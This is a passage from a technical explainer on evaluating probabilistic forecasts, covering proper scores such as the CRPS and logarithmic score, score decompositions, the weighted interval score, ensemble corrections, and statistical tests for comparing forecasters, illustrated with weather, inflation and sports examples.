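The first term is the uncertainty facing someone who knows only the long-run distribution. The second, called discrimination or resolution, is how much a correct reading of the forecasts could reduce that uncertainty. The third, miscalibration, is the penalty for taking the forecasts literally when they are wrong, and it is zero for an auto-calibrated forecaster.

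| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.564 |
| Climatological | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Sign-biased | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.826 | 1.390 |

The sign-biased forecasts contain as much useful information as the ideal ones, because anyone who noticed the reversed sign could recover $N(\mu_t, 1)$ from them. But a user who trusted them would lose far more from the reversed sign than they would gain from the information.

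Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, apply this split to the logarithmic score, which they call the divergence score. They use base-2 logarithms, so the score is the user's surprise at the outcome in bits. Heads on a fair coin scores one bit, and a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 scores about ten. They describe the average surprise as the uncertainty of the climate, minus the correct information in the forecasts, plus the wrong information.

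A single-valued forecast shows how much the last two can differ. If a forecaster predicts a river flow of 200 cubic metres per second and the flow turns out to be 210, the forecast was probably useful. But taken literally, it assigned 210 zero probability, so the wrong information is infinite. Weijs and colleagues conclude that users of such forecasts must be implicitly adding their own uncertainty, which they think the forecaster should do instead.

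The three terms are harder to estimate from real data than the total, because the evaluator has to group similar forecasts, as in tests of auto-calibration.

### When proper scores disagree

Every proper score ranks the ideal forecaster first in the long run. The ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on the score, because each score has its own divergence. Suppose the truth is $N(0, 1)$ and both forecasters have the right centre, but one uses a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other uses 3.

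| Forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, standard deviation 1 | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| Too narrow, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| Too wide, standard deviation 3 | 0.83 | 2.07 |

The narrow forecast has the better CRPS, but the wide one has the better logarithmic score because of a small number of periods. About 4.6% of outcomes fall more than 2 units from zero, where the narrow forecast has very little density, and these outcomes account for almost a quarter of its expected logarithmic score. The other 95.4% contribute 1.69 to the narrow forecast's logarithmic score and 1.97 to the wide one's, so without the outlying periods the narrow forecast would be better under both scores.

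Weijs and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with two forecasts of streamflow. Forecast A has the better CRPS, 9.59 against 12.24 for forecast B. But B has a higher density at the observed flow, so its logarithmic score is better, 3.92 against 4.18 for A.

More data will not necessarily settle such a disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with an infinite record, and they see no alternative to choosing the score carefully. The exception is when forecaster A knows everything that forecaster B knows and always issues the correct distribution given that knowledge. A could then have issued B's forecast, but propriety guarantees that doing so would not have improved A's expected score. A's expected score is therefore at least as good as B's under every proper score. Disagreements arise when forecasters are miscalibrated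 or when each knows something the other doesn't.

### Choosing a score

One way to choose a score is to ask what users will do with the forecasts. Suppose a farmer can pay $c$ to protect a crop worth 1 against frost, and does so whenever the forecast probability $p$ is above $c$. If frost comes, a farmer with $c$ above $p$ is unprotected and loses $1 - c$ more than with perfect foresight. Averaged over all farmers, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, this loss is $(1-p)^2/2$. If there is no frost, farmers with $c$ below $p$ have paid for nothing, and the average loss is $p^2/2$. These losses are half the Brier score $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if frost comes and 0 otherwise. Weijs and colleagues mention this interpretation of the Brier score. The CRPS adds up such scores over all thresholds, so it suits a group of users who care about many different thresholds.

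Suppose a gambler bets on a series of horse races, each time dividing all their money among the horses in proportion to their forecast probabilities. Each race multiplies the money by the winner's forecast probability times its odds. The difference between two gamblers' average logarithmic scores is therefore the difference in the growth rates of their money, if both bet at the same odds. A gambler who gave the winner zero probability loses everything and cannot recover, which matches the score's infinite penalty. That penalty fits a reservoir operator less well, since one who prepared for 200 cubic metres per second and got 210 may spill some water but can start again next month.

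Weijs and colleagues argue against fitting a model by scoring its forecasts on the money they save one particular user, because the costs retain only a small part of the information in the observations. They tested this with a rainfall and streamflow model of the French Broad River at Asheville, North Carolina. They fitted one version to minimise the cost of flood decisions, counting 0.2 for each precaution and 1.0 for each flood that came without one, and another to minimise the logarithmic score. They fitted both to data from 1961 and tested them on data from 1970 to 1978.

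| Version fitted to | Yearly cost in 1961 | Yearly cost in 1970–78 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of flood decisions | 1.6 | 2.47 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.8 | 2.29 |

The version fitted to costs did much better in its training year but slightly worse afterwards, even when judged by costs. It also consistently overpredicted low flows, because errors there cost nothing. The experiment covered only one river and one training year, and Weijs and colleagues accept that the result could differ for a model that represents floods well but dry periods badly. The experiment also doesn't help choose between the logarithmic score and the CRPS, since fitting to either uses every observation.

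Periods with widely spread outcomes dominate the average CRPS. If a forecaster's standard deviation is always 50% too large, the expected excess CRPS is 0.03 when the true standard deviation is 1 and 0.28 when it is 10. The expected excess logarithmic score is 0.13 in both cases. In an epidemic, the average CRPS may therefore mostly reflect the largest regions and the weeks around the peak. This weighting is reasonable if every hospital admission matters equally, but less so if every region matters equally. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a scaled version of the CRPS that corrects for this.

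Some users care mainly about extremes. The tempting solution is to score only the periods in which something extreme happened, but this makes a proper score improper. If the evaluator looks only at days with floods, the best forecast is a certain flood every day. More generally, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen explain that if the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best report has a density proportional to $w(y)\,g(y)$ instead of $g(y)$. The evaluator can safely weight the thresholds instead:

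$$\int w(x)\,\bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

This remains proper because the squared gap is a proper score at each threshold and every period counts, including those in which a forecaster wrongly predicted a flood.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores together. They find the logarithmic score more sensitive to a distribution's shape, and the CRPS more useful when forecasts don't take a standard form. If two proper scores disagree, a PIT histogram will often show why, as it would for the narrow and wide forecasters above.

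### Quantile losses and the weighted interval score

The CRPS also has a form that links it to the checks of medians and quantiles. Let $q$ be the forecast's quantile at level $p$. The quantile loss is

$$L_p(q, y) = 2\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - p\bigr)(q - y).$$

The quantile loss is the distance between the forecast quantile $q$ at level $p$ and the outcome, multiplied by $2p$ if the outcome is above $q$ and by $2(1-p)$ if it is below. For the 90% quantile, the loss is nine times as large when the outcome is 1 °C above as when it is 1 °C below. As $q$ increases, the expected loss changes at the rate $2(G(q) - p)$, where $G$ is the outcome's true distribution function, so the expected loss is lowest when $q$ is the true quantile. At $p = 0.5$, the loss is the absolute error of the median.

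Averaging the loss over all levels gives the CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_0^1 L_p\bigl(F^{-1}(p), y\bigr)\,dp.$$

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give this form as well, but their printed formula lacks the factor of 2 and so equals half the CRPS.

The median's error is thus only one of many terms in the CRPS, so the score distinguishes the earlier forecasters who issue $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 100)$. If $N(0, 1)$ is correct, both have an expected median error of 0.80, but their other quantiles differ, and their expected CRPS is 0.56 and 2.38 respectively.

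Many forecasters publish only some of their quantiles. The weighted interval score averages the loss over the quantiles available. The table shows this calculation for the temperature forecast with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, when the outcome is 23 °C.

| Level | Forecast quantile | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.7 °C | 0.63 °C |
| 25% | 18.7 °C | 2.17 °C |
| 50% | 20.0 °C | 3.00 °C |
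| 75% | 21.3 °C | 2.48 °C |
| 95% | 23.3 °C | 0.03 °C |
| Average | | 1.66 °C |

The CRPS for the same forecast is 1.99 °C. Five quantiles approximate it only roughly, but with a quantile at every whole percentage from 1% to 99%, the average is 2.01 °C.

The name comes from grouping the quantiles into central intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1 - \alpha$, the interval score is its width plus a penalty for a miss:

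$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance from the outcome to the interval}).$$

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. With $K$ intervals and a median $m$, the weighted interval score is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{2K+1}\left(|m - y| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

In the example, the widths of the 50% and 90% intervals contribute 0.40 °C to the score. The other 1.26 °C comes from the outcome being above the median and above the 50% interval. Averaged over many periods, these parts help show whether wide intervals or misses add more to a forecaster's score, and whether the misses are mostly on one side.

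The weighted interval score is not strictly proper, because it depends only on the reported quantiles. In the example, the forecaster could place the top 5% of the probability anywhere above 23.3 °C without changing the score. A user who worries about temperatures above 30 °C would need the forecast to include a higher quantile.

### Small ensembles

An ensemble with members $x_1, \dots, x_m$ has a CRPS too, if we treat it as a distribution that gives each member a probability of $1/m$:

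$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_i - x_j|.$$

The double sum has $m^2$ terms, and $m$ of them compare a member with itself, giving a distance of zero. The formula therefore underestimates the average distance between two draws from the underlying distribution, and subtracts too little. If the ensemble comes from the correct distribution, its expected score is $1 + 1/m$ times that of the full distribution, which is 10% too high with 10 members and 2% too high with 50.

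This can reverse a ranking. If the true distribution is $N(0, 1)$, an ensemble of 10 draws from it has an expected score of 0.621. An ensemble of 50 draws from a distribution whose standard deviation is 50% too large has an expected score of 0.609, so the larger ensemble ranks better despite its wrong spread.

The formula also favors overconfident forecasts. When the true standard deviation is 1, an ensemble of 10 members drawn from a normal distribution with the right mean gets its best expected score if that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.83. The best value is 0.96 with 50 members and zero with a single member, because the score for one member is the absolute error.

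Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a correction for small ensembles that replaces $2m^2$ with $2m(m-1)$, so that the average covers only pairs of different members. The corrected score is an unbiased estimate of the CRPS of the underlying distribution. In the example, the expected scores become 0.564 for the correct distribution and 0.592 for the wide one, whatever the ensemble size.

The correction assumes that the members are random draws, so a forecaster who chooses them deliberately can exploit it. If an ensemble has two members and the outcome falls between them, the corrected score is zero, however far apart they are. Someone who always issued −1,000 °C and 1,000 °C would get a perfect score every day. The uncorrected score does not have this weakness and is the right one if users will treat the ensemble as the forecast. The corrected score is better for judging the model that produced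 the ensemble, for example when a weather service tests a new model with 10 members before running it with 50.

### A CRPS for single-valued forecasts

Some forecasting models produce only one value per period, so they have no spread to score. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare such models using the CRPS. It focuses on comparing physics-based weather models with neural networks trained on past weather. Researchers usually compare these by root mean squared error, which may unfairly favour the networks because they are trained to minimise this kind of error and the physics-based models aren't.

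The method first turns each model's values into probabilistic forecasts. It takes all pairs of model value and outcome in the test period and finds the set of distributions with the lowest average CRPS, provided that no quantile is lower for a higher model value. The average CRPS of these distributions is the potential CRPS. It is zero if equal model values always have equal outcomes and higher values never have lower outcomes. It can't exceed the average CRPS of forecasting the distribution of all test outcomes every time.

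Only the order of a model's values affects the result. In a simulation with 10,000 periods, Gneiting and colleagues compared four models that reported different summaries of the same information.

| Value reported | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the weather | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| Mean of the outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Median of the outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
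| 90% quantile of the outcome | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

They then applied the measure to 2020 forecasts of air pressure, temperature and wind speed near the surface, made one to ten days ahead. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, had a lower potential CRPS than the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for every variable and lead time. It also scored better than Pangu-Weather, another neural network. Pangu-Weather was generally better than the ECMWF model for pressure and wind but worse for temperature.

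In that comparison, all three models started from the same ECMWF estimate of the current weather, which also served as the record of what happened. When the networks started from a different re-analysis, the rankings for pressure and wind generally stayed the same. For temperature, how the ECMWF model ranked against the networks depended on the lead time and the record used as the truth.

The potential CRPS does not penalise any error that a user could correct by relabelling the forecast values without changing their order. A model that is always 10 °C too warm gets the same result as one with no bias. A model that reverses the order, as the sign-biased forecaster does, gets no credit for its information. Over a long record, the potential CRPS of its median would be 0.80, the same as the climatological forecaster's. The relabelling uses outcomes from the test period, so the result is somewhat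 better than a real forecaster could have achieved with the same method.

ECMWF runs an ensemble alongside its high-resolution model, so Gneiting and colleagues could compare the potential CRPS of the single forecast with the ensemble's actual CRPS. The two were very close across places and lead times. The potential CRPS was slightly too optimistic one day ahead and too pessimistic at seven and ten days, when the ensemble's extra information about possible weather patterns probably matters most.

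## How many periods are needed to tell two forecasts apart

The difference between two forecasters' average proper scores estimates how much closer one is to the truth, but over a short record the worse forecaster can score better by luck. Under the logarithmic score, even the climatological forecaster beats the ideal forecaster in about a fifth of periods, when the outcome falls far from $\mu_t$ but close to the long-run average of zero.

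Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives an example with two sets of forecasts for US inflation. Forecasts from a survey have a mean squared error of 1.80, and forecasts derived from bond prices have 1.92. One of the two would almost certainly have come out ahead even if they were equally good, so the evaluator needs to know whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky". The evidence is in the score differences,

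$$d_t = S(A_t, y_t) - S(B_t, y_t),$$

which are positive in periods when forecaster B did better. A large average difference favours B, but less so if the individual differences vary widely.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score and calculate $d_t$ for every period.
2. Take the average, $\bar d$.
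3. Estimate the standard error of $\bar d$. If the differences are independent, this is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.
4. Divide $\bar d$ by its standard error. If the forecasters have equal expected scores and the record is long, the result is approximately a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a two-sided 5% test rejects equality beyond ±1.96.

The evaluator doesn't need to know how the forecasters work, which is consistent with the prequential principle. The test assumes that $d_t$ has a constant mean, a finite variance, and correlations that depend only on how far apart two periods are. Economic data rarely meet these conditions, but Diebold points out that some disturbances affect both forecasters and cancel in the difference. He recommends plotting the differences to look for trends and breaks.

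The third step needs a correction if the differences are correlated over time. Let $\gamma_k$ be the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart. The variance of the average is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\gamma_k\right),$$

where the evaluator estimates each $\gamma_k$ from the record and usually chooses weights $w_k$ that shrink as $k$ grows.

In the earlier example of weekly forecasts of a random walk four weeks ahead, the errors had correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at lags of one, two and three weeks. If two forecasters issue normal distributions with the same medians but different spreads, the difference in their logarithmic scores depends on the squared error, whose correlations are the squares of these numbers: 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.0625, which sum to 0.875. The variance of the average difference is therefore $1 + 2 \times 0.875 = 2.75$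 times what it would be if the weeks were independent. Two years of weekly forecasts then have an effective sample size of $104 / 2.75$, or about 38.

Short records make these correlations hard to estimate. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimated variance is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead, and the test then can't be calculated. Suitable weights on the correlations prevent negative estimates, but the variance estimate remains imprecise. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed‐smoothing asymptotics*, allow for this imprecision by using larger critical values. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, find that this adjustment also works for density forecasts,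 and apply it to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters.

### Two sample-size calculations

Before collecting any data, an evaluator can work out roughly how many periods the test will need. Suppose the differences are independent with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. To have an 80% chance of rejecting equality in a two-sided 5% test, the expected average must be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors from zero. That requires

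$$n = \left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

First, take the climatological forecaster as A and the ideal forecaster as B. The outcome is $y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$, and the difference in logarithmic scores is

$$d_t = \tfrac12\log 2 + \tfrac14 y_t^2 - \tfrac12\varepsilon_t^2.$$

On average $y_t^2$ is 2 and $\varepsilon_t^2$ is 1, so the last two terms of $d_t$ cancel and its mean is $\tfrac12\log 2 = 0.347$. The variances of $y_t^2$ and $\varepsilon_t^2$ are 8 and 2, and their covariance is 2. The variance of $d_t$ is therefore $\tfrac{8}{16} + \tfrac{2}{4} - 2 \times \tfrac18 \times 2 = 0.5$, and its standard deviation is 0.707. The evaluator needs about 33 periods, or a couple more if the standard deviation has to be estimated.

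This is an easy case because one forecaster knows much more than the other. For a harder one, suppose the truth is $N(0, 1)$ in every period. Forecaster B issues exactly that, while A's standard deviation is 20% too large. Now

$$d_t = \log 1.2 - \tfrac12\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1.44}\right)y_t^2 = 0.182 - 0.153\,y_t^2,$$

with a mean of 0.0295 and a standard deviation of 0.216. The evaluator needs about 420 periods, or 105 years of quarterly data.

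The correct forecaster scores better in 73% of these periods, but never by more than 0.18. When the outcome is two standard deviations from the centre, the wide forecaster scores better by 0.43. A few unusual outcomes can therefore offset the correct forecaster's small advantages over many periods.

| A's standard deviation is too large by | Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference | Periods needed |
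|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.123 | 1,620 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 0.216 | 420 |
| 50% | 0.128 | 0.393 | 75 |

Halving a small error in the spread roughly quadruples the number of periods needed. That number also depends on the score used. With the CRPS, the 20% error takes about 510 periods to detect.

These calculations assume that the evaluator scores both forecasters on the same outcomes. In the second example, A's and B's scores have standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.71, but the scores rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less. An evaluator who compared A's average from one set of periods with B's average from another would need about 16 times as many periods for each forecaster.

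It takes less data to show that A is wrong than to show that B is better. A scores worse than B on average if the mean of $y_t^2$ is below 1.19, the value at which $d_t$ is zero. A's forecast implies a mean of 1.44, which is further from the actual mean of 1 than 1.19 is. If the rest of A's forecast is assumed to be right, a chi-squared test of its variance would need about 125 periods for the same 80% chance of rejection.

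### Many places in one period

Forecasts for different places in the same period are not separate trials, because one storm or one new virus variant can cause most of the score differences in that period. This is true even when a weather service forecasts for hundreds of stations every day, or an epidemic hub for dozens of regions every week.

If the differences at $m$ places all have the same variance, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, one period is worth

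$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 50 places and a correlation of 0.2, this is 4.6. Adding another 450 places raises it only to 5.0, and it can never exceed $1/\rho = 5$.

Treating all 50 places as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 3.3. Over a long record, a test designed to reject 5% of pairs of equally good forecasts would then reject about 55% of them. The simplest remedy is to average the differences over all places in each period and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the resulting series. The extra places still help. In the example with the 20% error in spread, 50 such places would reduce the number of periods needed from 420 to about 91, which is still almost 23 years of quarterly data.

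Correlation over time also matters. RespiCast's evaluation covered many countries and weekly forecasting rounds, but only two winters. If one model does better because it suits one winter's influenza strain, its advantage may appear in most countries and weeks of that winter and vanish in the next.

### Comparisons of real forecasts

Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, tests the Bank of England's inflation forecasts for the 40 quarters from 2014 to 2023. Each forecast is a single value, the most likely inflation rate for that quarter, but the test works the same way for densities. One benchmark repeats the latest inflation rate, and another, an autoregression, predicts inflation from its recent values.

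Coroneo tests each half of the record separately, because errors were much larger during the inflation surge of the second half. With 20 quarters in each half, the correction for small samples raises the 5% critical value from 1.96 to 2.57. In the second half, from 2019 to 2023, the Bank's mean absolute error one quarter ahead was 0.61 percentage points, compared with 1.67 for repeating the latest rate and 1.15 for the autoregression. Both differences were significant under absolute error, but the results for this period depended heavily on the error measure. Eight quarters ahead, the mean absolute errors of the Bank and the autoregression were almost equal, at 3.06 and 3.04 points.

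A Treasury survey of about 30 professional forecasters was a tougher benchmark. It asks about inflation in the fourth quarter of each year, so there were only 20 outcomes from 2004 to 2023. Coroneo compared the Bank with the survey at three horizons using four error measures and found one significant difference, in the Bank's favour. This is weak evidence, because twelve tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false rejections on average. But the other eleven results don't show that the Bank and the survey are equally good. With 20 independent outcomes and the ordinary critical value, a test would have only a 59% chance of finding a significant difference in logarithmic scores even between the ideal and climatological forecasters.

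Longer records can also be inconclusive. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) compares US inflation forecasts by professional forecasters and ordinary consumers over 154 quarters. The professionals had better average scores, but the difference was typically not significant. The paper then splits the scores into miscalibration and discrimination and tests each part. The two groups were similarly calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at distinguishing periods of higher and lower inflation. Testing one part can be more powerful because noise in the other part no longer obscures the difference.

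They also examine forecasts of daily US stock market risk from 2008 to 2022. For forecasts of variance, a model that uses prices from within each day had an average penalty of 1.78, against 2.52 for GARCH, a standard model that uses only daily returns. This difference was significant at the 1% level. For forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns, the penalties were 4.02 and 4.09, and 14 years of daily data were not enough to tell the two models apart. Returns should fall below a correct 1% quantile on only about 35 days in that period, and those days strongly influence the result.

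Some rankings come with no estimate of noise. Aitchison and colleagues' best combination of AI forecasters scored 1.7 points lower over 113 questions when they left out Grok 4, but they did not calculate confidence intervals. They therefore regard the exact sizes of the models' contributions as indicative, but the order as robust. Suppose that leaving out Grok 4 typically changed the combined forecast from 70%, the true probability, to 65%. The difference in score would have a standard deviation of 15 points per question and a standard error of 1.4 points over 113 independent questions. A gap of 1.7 points could easily be luck, and so could the order of the smaller gaps. The researchers also chose the best combination by its score on these same questions, so replacing any member could only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

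### Predicting which forecast will do better

The Diebold-Mariano test concerns average performance, but a user may want to know which forecast to trust next time. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test the stricter hypothesis that

$$\mathbb{E}\,[d_{t+1} \mid \text{information available at time } t] = 0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the Giacomini-White hypothesis is true, nothing known today helps to predict which forecast will score better in the next period. Suppose forecaster A's expected score is better by 0.1 in every winter month and forecaster B's is better by 0.1 in every summer month. Their expected scores are equal over the year, so the Diebold-Mariano hypothesis holds, but the Giacomini-White hypothesis fails because the season predicts which forecaster will do better. The user can therefore expect better scores by switching forecasters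 twice a year.

To test this hypothesis, the evaluator chooses variables known when the forecasters issued their forecasts, such as the season or the previous score difference. Under the hypothesis, the product of $d_{t+1}$ and each variable has an expected value of zero, and the test checks whether the averages of these products are jointly too far from zero. The test can only detect patterns related to the chosen variables. Diebold notes that his test extends in a similar way, for example by adding a variable for the stage of the business cycle.

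Giacomini and White also evaluate the whole forecasting method, including how it estimates parameters and how much past data it uses, whereas earlier tests compared models as if their parameters were known exactly. Estimation matters because a correct model with many parameters can forecast worse than a simple, slightly wrong one when data are limited. In their application, three methods used 146 monthly US economic series to forecast four price indexes and four measures of real activity. For the price indexes, the test could not distinguish any of the three from an autoregression.

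Diebold objects to using such tests to choose between models, arguing that holding back part of the data to test forecasts wastes information that a comparison on the full sample would use. This objection does not apply to an evaluator who has only the issued forecasts and the outcomes.

### Checking the scores as outcomes arrive

The Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests, like ordinary tests of calibration, are not valid if the evaluator checks the scores as they come in and stops once the difference is significant. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a false result. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulate equally good forecasters over 600 periods. If the evaluator also checks after 150, 300 and 450 periods, a 5% test rejects equality 12% of the time. They note that the same problem can arise with old data when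 researchers first try a method on a small part and continue only if the results are promising.

Their solution uses e-values, the bets that Arnold and colleagues use to test calibration. Here the evaluator bets against the claim that an established forecaster scores at least as well as a new one in every period. Suppose the established forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain and the new one gives 40%. Under the Brier score, the new forecaster does better by 0.28 if it rains and worse by 0.12 if it doesn't. A suitable bet multiplies the evaluator's money by 2.17 if it rains and by 0.5 if it doesn't. The expected factor is 1 if the true probability of rain is 30%, where the two forecasts have equal expected scores, and below 1 if the true probability is lower. As in the calibration test, the evaluator can reject the claim at the 5% level once the money has grown twentyfold.

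For density forecasts, a simple bet can be built from the logarithmic score. Each period, the evaluator multiplies the money by B's density at the outcome divided by A's, so the logarithm of the money is the sum of the score differences. If A's distributions are correct, the expected factor is 1. If B's are correct, the logarithm grows on average by the mean score difference each period. In the example with the 20% error in spread, the money then takes a little over 100 periods on average to reach 20 times the starting amount. Reaching that amount rejects only the claim that A's forecasts are exactly right, which is easier than showing that B has the better average score.

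Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, say that Henzi and Ziegel test a claim that is too strong for most comparisons. If a new forecaster is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on every other day, the claim is false and a powerful enough test will reject it, but this doesn't mean that the new forecaster is generally better. Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average expected score difference up to each period, with a confidence interval that the evaluator can check at any time. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the correct average. The method doesn't assume that the differences have a constant mean, but its basic version requires a bounded score, such as the Brier score.

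Both pairs of researchers apply their methods to rain forecasts at four airports. The table compares two ways of converting an ensemble into a probability of rain one day ahead. One is a flexible method that assumes little except that rain is more likely when the ensemble predicts more of it. The other is a simple version of logistic regression.

| Airport | Days | Brier score, flexible method | Brier score, simple regression | E-value from Henzi and Ziegel | One-sided Diebold-Mariano p-value | Did Choe and Ramdas find a difference on average? |
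|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels | 1,703 | 0.107 | 0.118 | 5 billion | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Frankfurt | 1,809 | 0.109 | 0.114 | 160 billion | 0.02 | No |
| London Heathrow | 1,128 | 0.135 | 0.139 | 15 | 0.13 | No |
| Zurich | 1,621 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 30,000 | 0.006 | No |

For Frankfurt, the conclusion depends on which claim is tested. The e-value is overwhelming evidence against the claim that the simple regression was at least as good every day, but Choe and Ramdas' 90% interval for the average difference still included zero after 1,809 days. The ordinary test did find a difference, but it is valid only if the evaluator looks at the results once. Methods that remain valid when the evaluator can look at any time have wider intervals and less powerful tests.

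With enough outcomes, sequential methods can detect very small differences. Choe and Ramdas compared probabilities from betting odds with those from the website FiveThirtyEight for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The average Brier score was better for the betting odds by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. For comparison, if every game were an even contest and one forecaster always said 50% while another always said 54%, their expected Brier scores would differ by 0.0016. A single test at a fixed time would need about 4,900 games, or about two years of baseball, to detect this difference with 80% power.

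*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends this approach to comparing more than two forecasters at once and to unbounded scores such as the CRPS. Its case studies cover COVID-19 deaths and wind gusts.

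## What outcomes alone cannot show about a forecast

### Good scores in easy periods

A longer record makes an average score more precise, but it doesn't show whether the score is good, because the score includes the unknown entropy of the true distributions. If a temperature forecaster's average CRPS falls from one year to the next, the forecaster may have improved, or the weather may have become easier to forecast.

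A long record gives only an upper bound on the entropy, since no forecaster can score below the entropy on average. The entropy could be far below the best score anyone has achieved, as it would be in Tsyplakov's scrambled series if nobody knew the formula.

The usual remedy is to score a reference forecast over the same periods. If the climatological forecaster's CRPS also fell by a quarter, the second year was probably easier. But this reference corrects only for how widely the outcomes vary, not for how predictable they are. Suppose the outcomes always have a variance of 1, but information available in advance explains half of that variance in one decade and a fifth in the next. The ideal forecaster's expected CRPS rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while the climatological forecaster's stays at 0.56, so the ideal forecaster seems to have lost skill. A competitor with similar information is a better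 reference because its score would have risen too.

The forecasts also imply a reference score, the average of $S(F_t, F_t)$, which is the expected score if the outcomes really came from the forecaster's distributions. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, call this the self-score and use it to study the signal-to-noise paradox in climate forecasting. The paradox is that in some ensembles, the average of the members correlates better with the actual outcome than with the individual members, so the model seems to predict the real world better than it predicts itself.

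In the setting of the five artificial forecasters, someone who issued $N(\mu_t/2, 1.75)$ would produce this paradox by understating the signal and overstating the noise. The forecast mean has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome but only 0.35 with a random draw from the forecast. Under the CRPS, the self-score is 0.75, while the actual expected score is 0.64 and would fall to 0.56 after perfect recalibration. A score better than the self-score therefore does not always indicate an easy period.

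Bröcker and Bach divide the self-score by the entropy of the average forecast, which gives 0.94 here. They then divide the recalibrated score by the entropy of the long-run outcomes, which gives 0.71. The ratio of the two is 1.32, and any ratio above 1 means that the forecasts contain more skill than their stated probabilities imply. The method works with any proper score, whereas the usual correlations require numerical outcomes. Bröcker and Bach applied it to seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that affects European winters. Earlier researchers had found the paradox in these data, but Bröcker and Bach's results were less clear-cut and depended on the measure.

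### Passing calibration tests without knowledge

Taylor's dishonest forecaster gets a flat PIT histogram but fails once the evaluator groups similar forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a cleverer forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this kind of check too in the long run, whatever the weather. For rain forecasts, the evaluator groups days by the forecast probability and checks, for example, that it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

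The forecaster has to use random numbers. If the forecasts followed a fixed rule, an adversary who knew the rule could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every group of forecasts would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Random numbers prevent this because the adversary must choose the weather without knowing which forecast the forecaster will draw.

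One simple way to keep forecasts close to the observed frequencies is to choose at random between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on three more of the 40% days than the forecasts implied, and on three fewer of the 50% days. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow. A 50% forecast reduces one of the errors if it rains, and a 40% forecast reduces the other if it stays dry. The sum of the two squared errors is now 18, and averaged over the coin toss it rises to 18.6 with rain or 18.5 without. The errors therefore can't grow quickly whether or not it rains, so over a long record the frequency of rain in each large group of days with the same forecast ends up close to that forecast.

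*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a more general proof that treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew how nature would randomise could be nearly calibrated by calculating the probability of rain each day and rounding it to the nearest allowed forecast. The minimax theorem then implies that some random strategy does as well without this knowledge.

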